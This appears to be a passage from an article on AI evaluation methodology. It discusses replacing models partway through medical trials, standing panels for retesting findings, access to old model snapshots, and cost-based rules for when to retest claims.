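Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing medical trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. The trial would then test a way of using a model, such as giving patients a chatbot before they see a doctor, rather than a particular product. The paper doesn't estimate what this would cost.

The main drawback of replacing the model during a trial is probably lost precision. Suppose a trial has 600 people with a chatbot and 600 without, and about 45% of each group make the right decision. The margin of error for the difference is about 5.6 points. If the researchers replace the model halfway through, each model has only 300 users and 300 controls, and the margin for each grows to about 8 points. Pooling the two halves restores the precision but gives an average over two models, one of which may be obsolete.

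The researchers would also need to keep recruiting controls after the model changes, since the participants or the alternatives available to them may change too. To compare the two models directly, they would have to randomly assign people to one or the other during the same period. A regulator who approves a specific product would need evidence about that product, but the design suits a health service that wants to know whether to offer chatbots at all, provided that it tests each replacement before patients use it.

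### Standing panels and old snapshots

Queen and Zou retested 50 findings once. A standing panel of findings, retested with every major model release, would let readers look up whether a claim still holds. Building the panel would be most of the work, since each further round needs little more than computing time and someone to check the results.

Such a panel would produce false alarms. If it tested 50 unchanged findings at the usual 5% threshold, two or three would appear to have changed with each release. The people running it should therefore repeat a surprising result before announcing it. Fixed public prompts would also leak into training data, and developers could train their models to pass them, so the people running the panel would have to replace some tasks regularly and keep others private. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public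 to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which is one way to find replacements. But a panel that keeps only questions current models fail would make progress look slower than it is.

Retests also require access to old models. The GSM-Symbolic retest, for example, used GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot. Developers could keep such snapshots available to researchers after withdrawing them from ordinary users, but running a rarely used model ties up expensive hardware, and an old model may have weaker safeguards than its successor. Developers could reduce both problems by storing the model and running it only for approved studies, though they would still control who can check their claims.

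Researchers can publish the model's answer to every task themselves, which is cheaper. A later team could then compare a new model with the old one task by task, even after the old model is no longer available. In the worked example, the published answers would preserve the 40% and the paired comparison in the old set-up. They wouldn't provide the 50%, because that requires running the old model in a set-up that didn't exist when the model was first evaluated.

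### When to retest, and when not to

A claim should come with an expiry condition that someone can check. In the worked example, the claim might expire after six months, or when the developer releases a new model or raises the maximum thinking budget, whichever comes first. Six months is a reasonable default for mathematics and programming, where models change fastest. Claims about a model's taste in prose can probably go longer without a retest. Legal duties and company policies may require an earlier retest.

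A retest is worth its cost only if the result could change what somebody does. Suppose a retest costs £20,000 and could prevent a mistake that would cost £200,000. If it has a 5% chance of preventing the mistake, the expected benefit is £10,000, and the money is better spent elsewhere. At 30%, the expected benefit rises to £60,000, and the retest is worth running. For biological weapons, the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of finding a danger can justify an expensive test.

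A spot check, rather than a full evaluation, is usually enough to confirm that a new model can still do what its predecessor did reliably. If the model solves 20 out of 20 randomly chosen tasks, its true success rate is probably above 86%. Rerunning a test is also not worthwhile if it is too small to detect the change that matters. For example, 200 tasks with one run per model are too few to detect a 3-point change, so an evaluator who needs that precision should spend the money on more tasks first.
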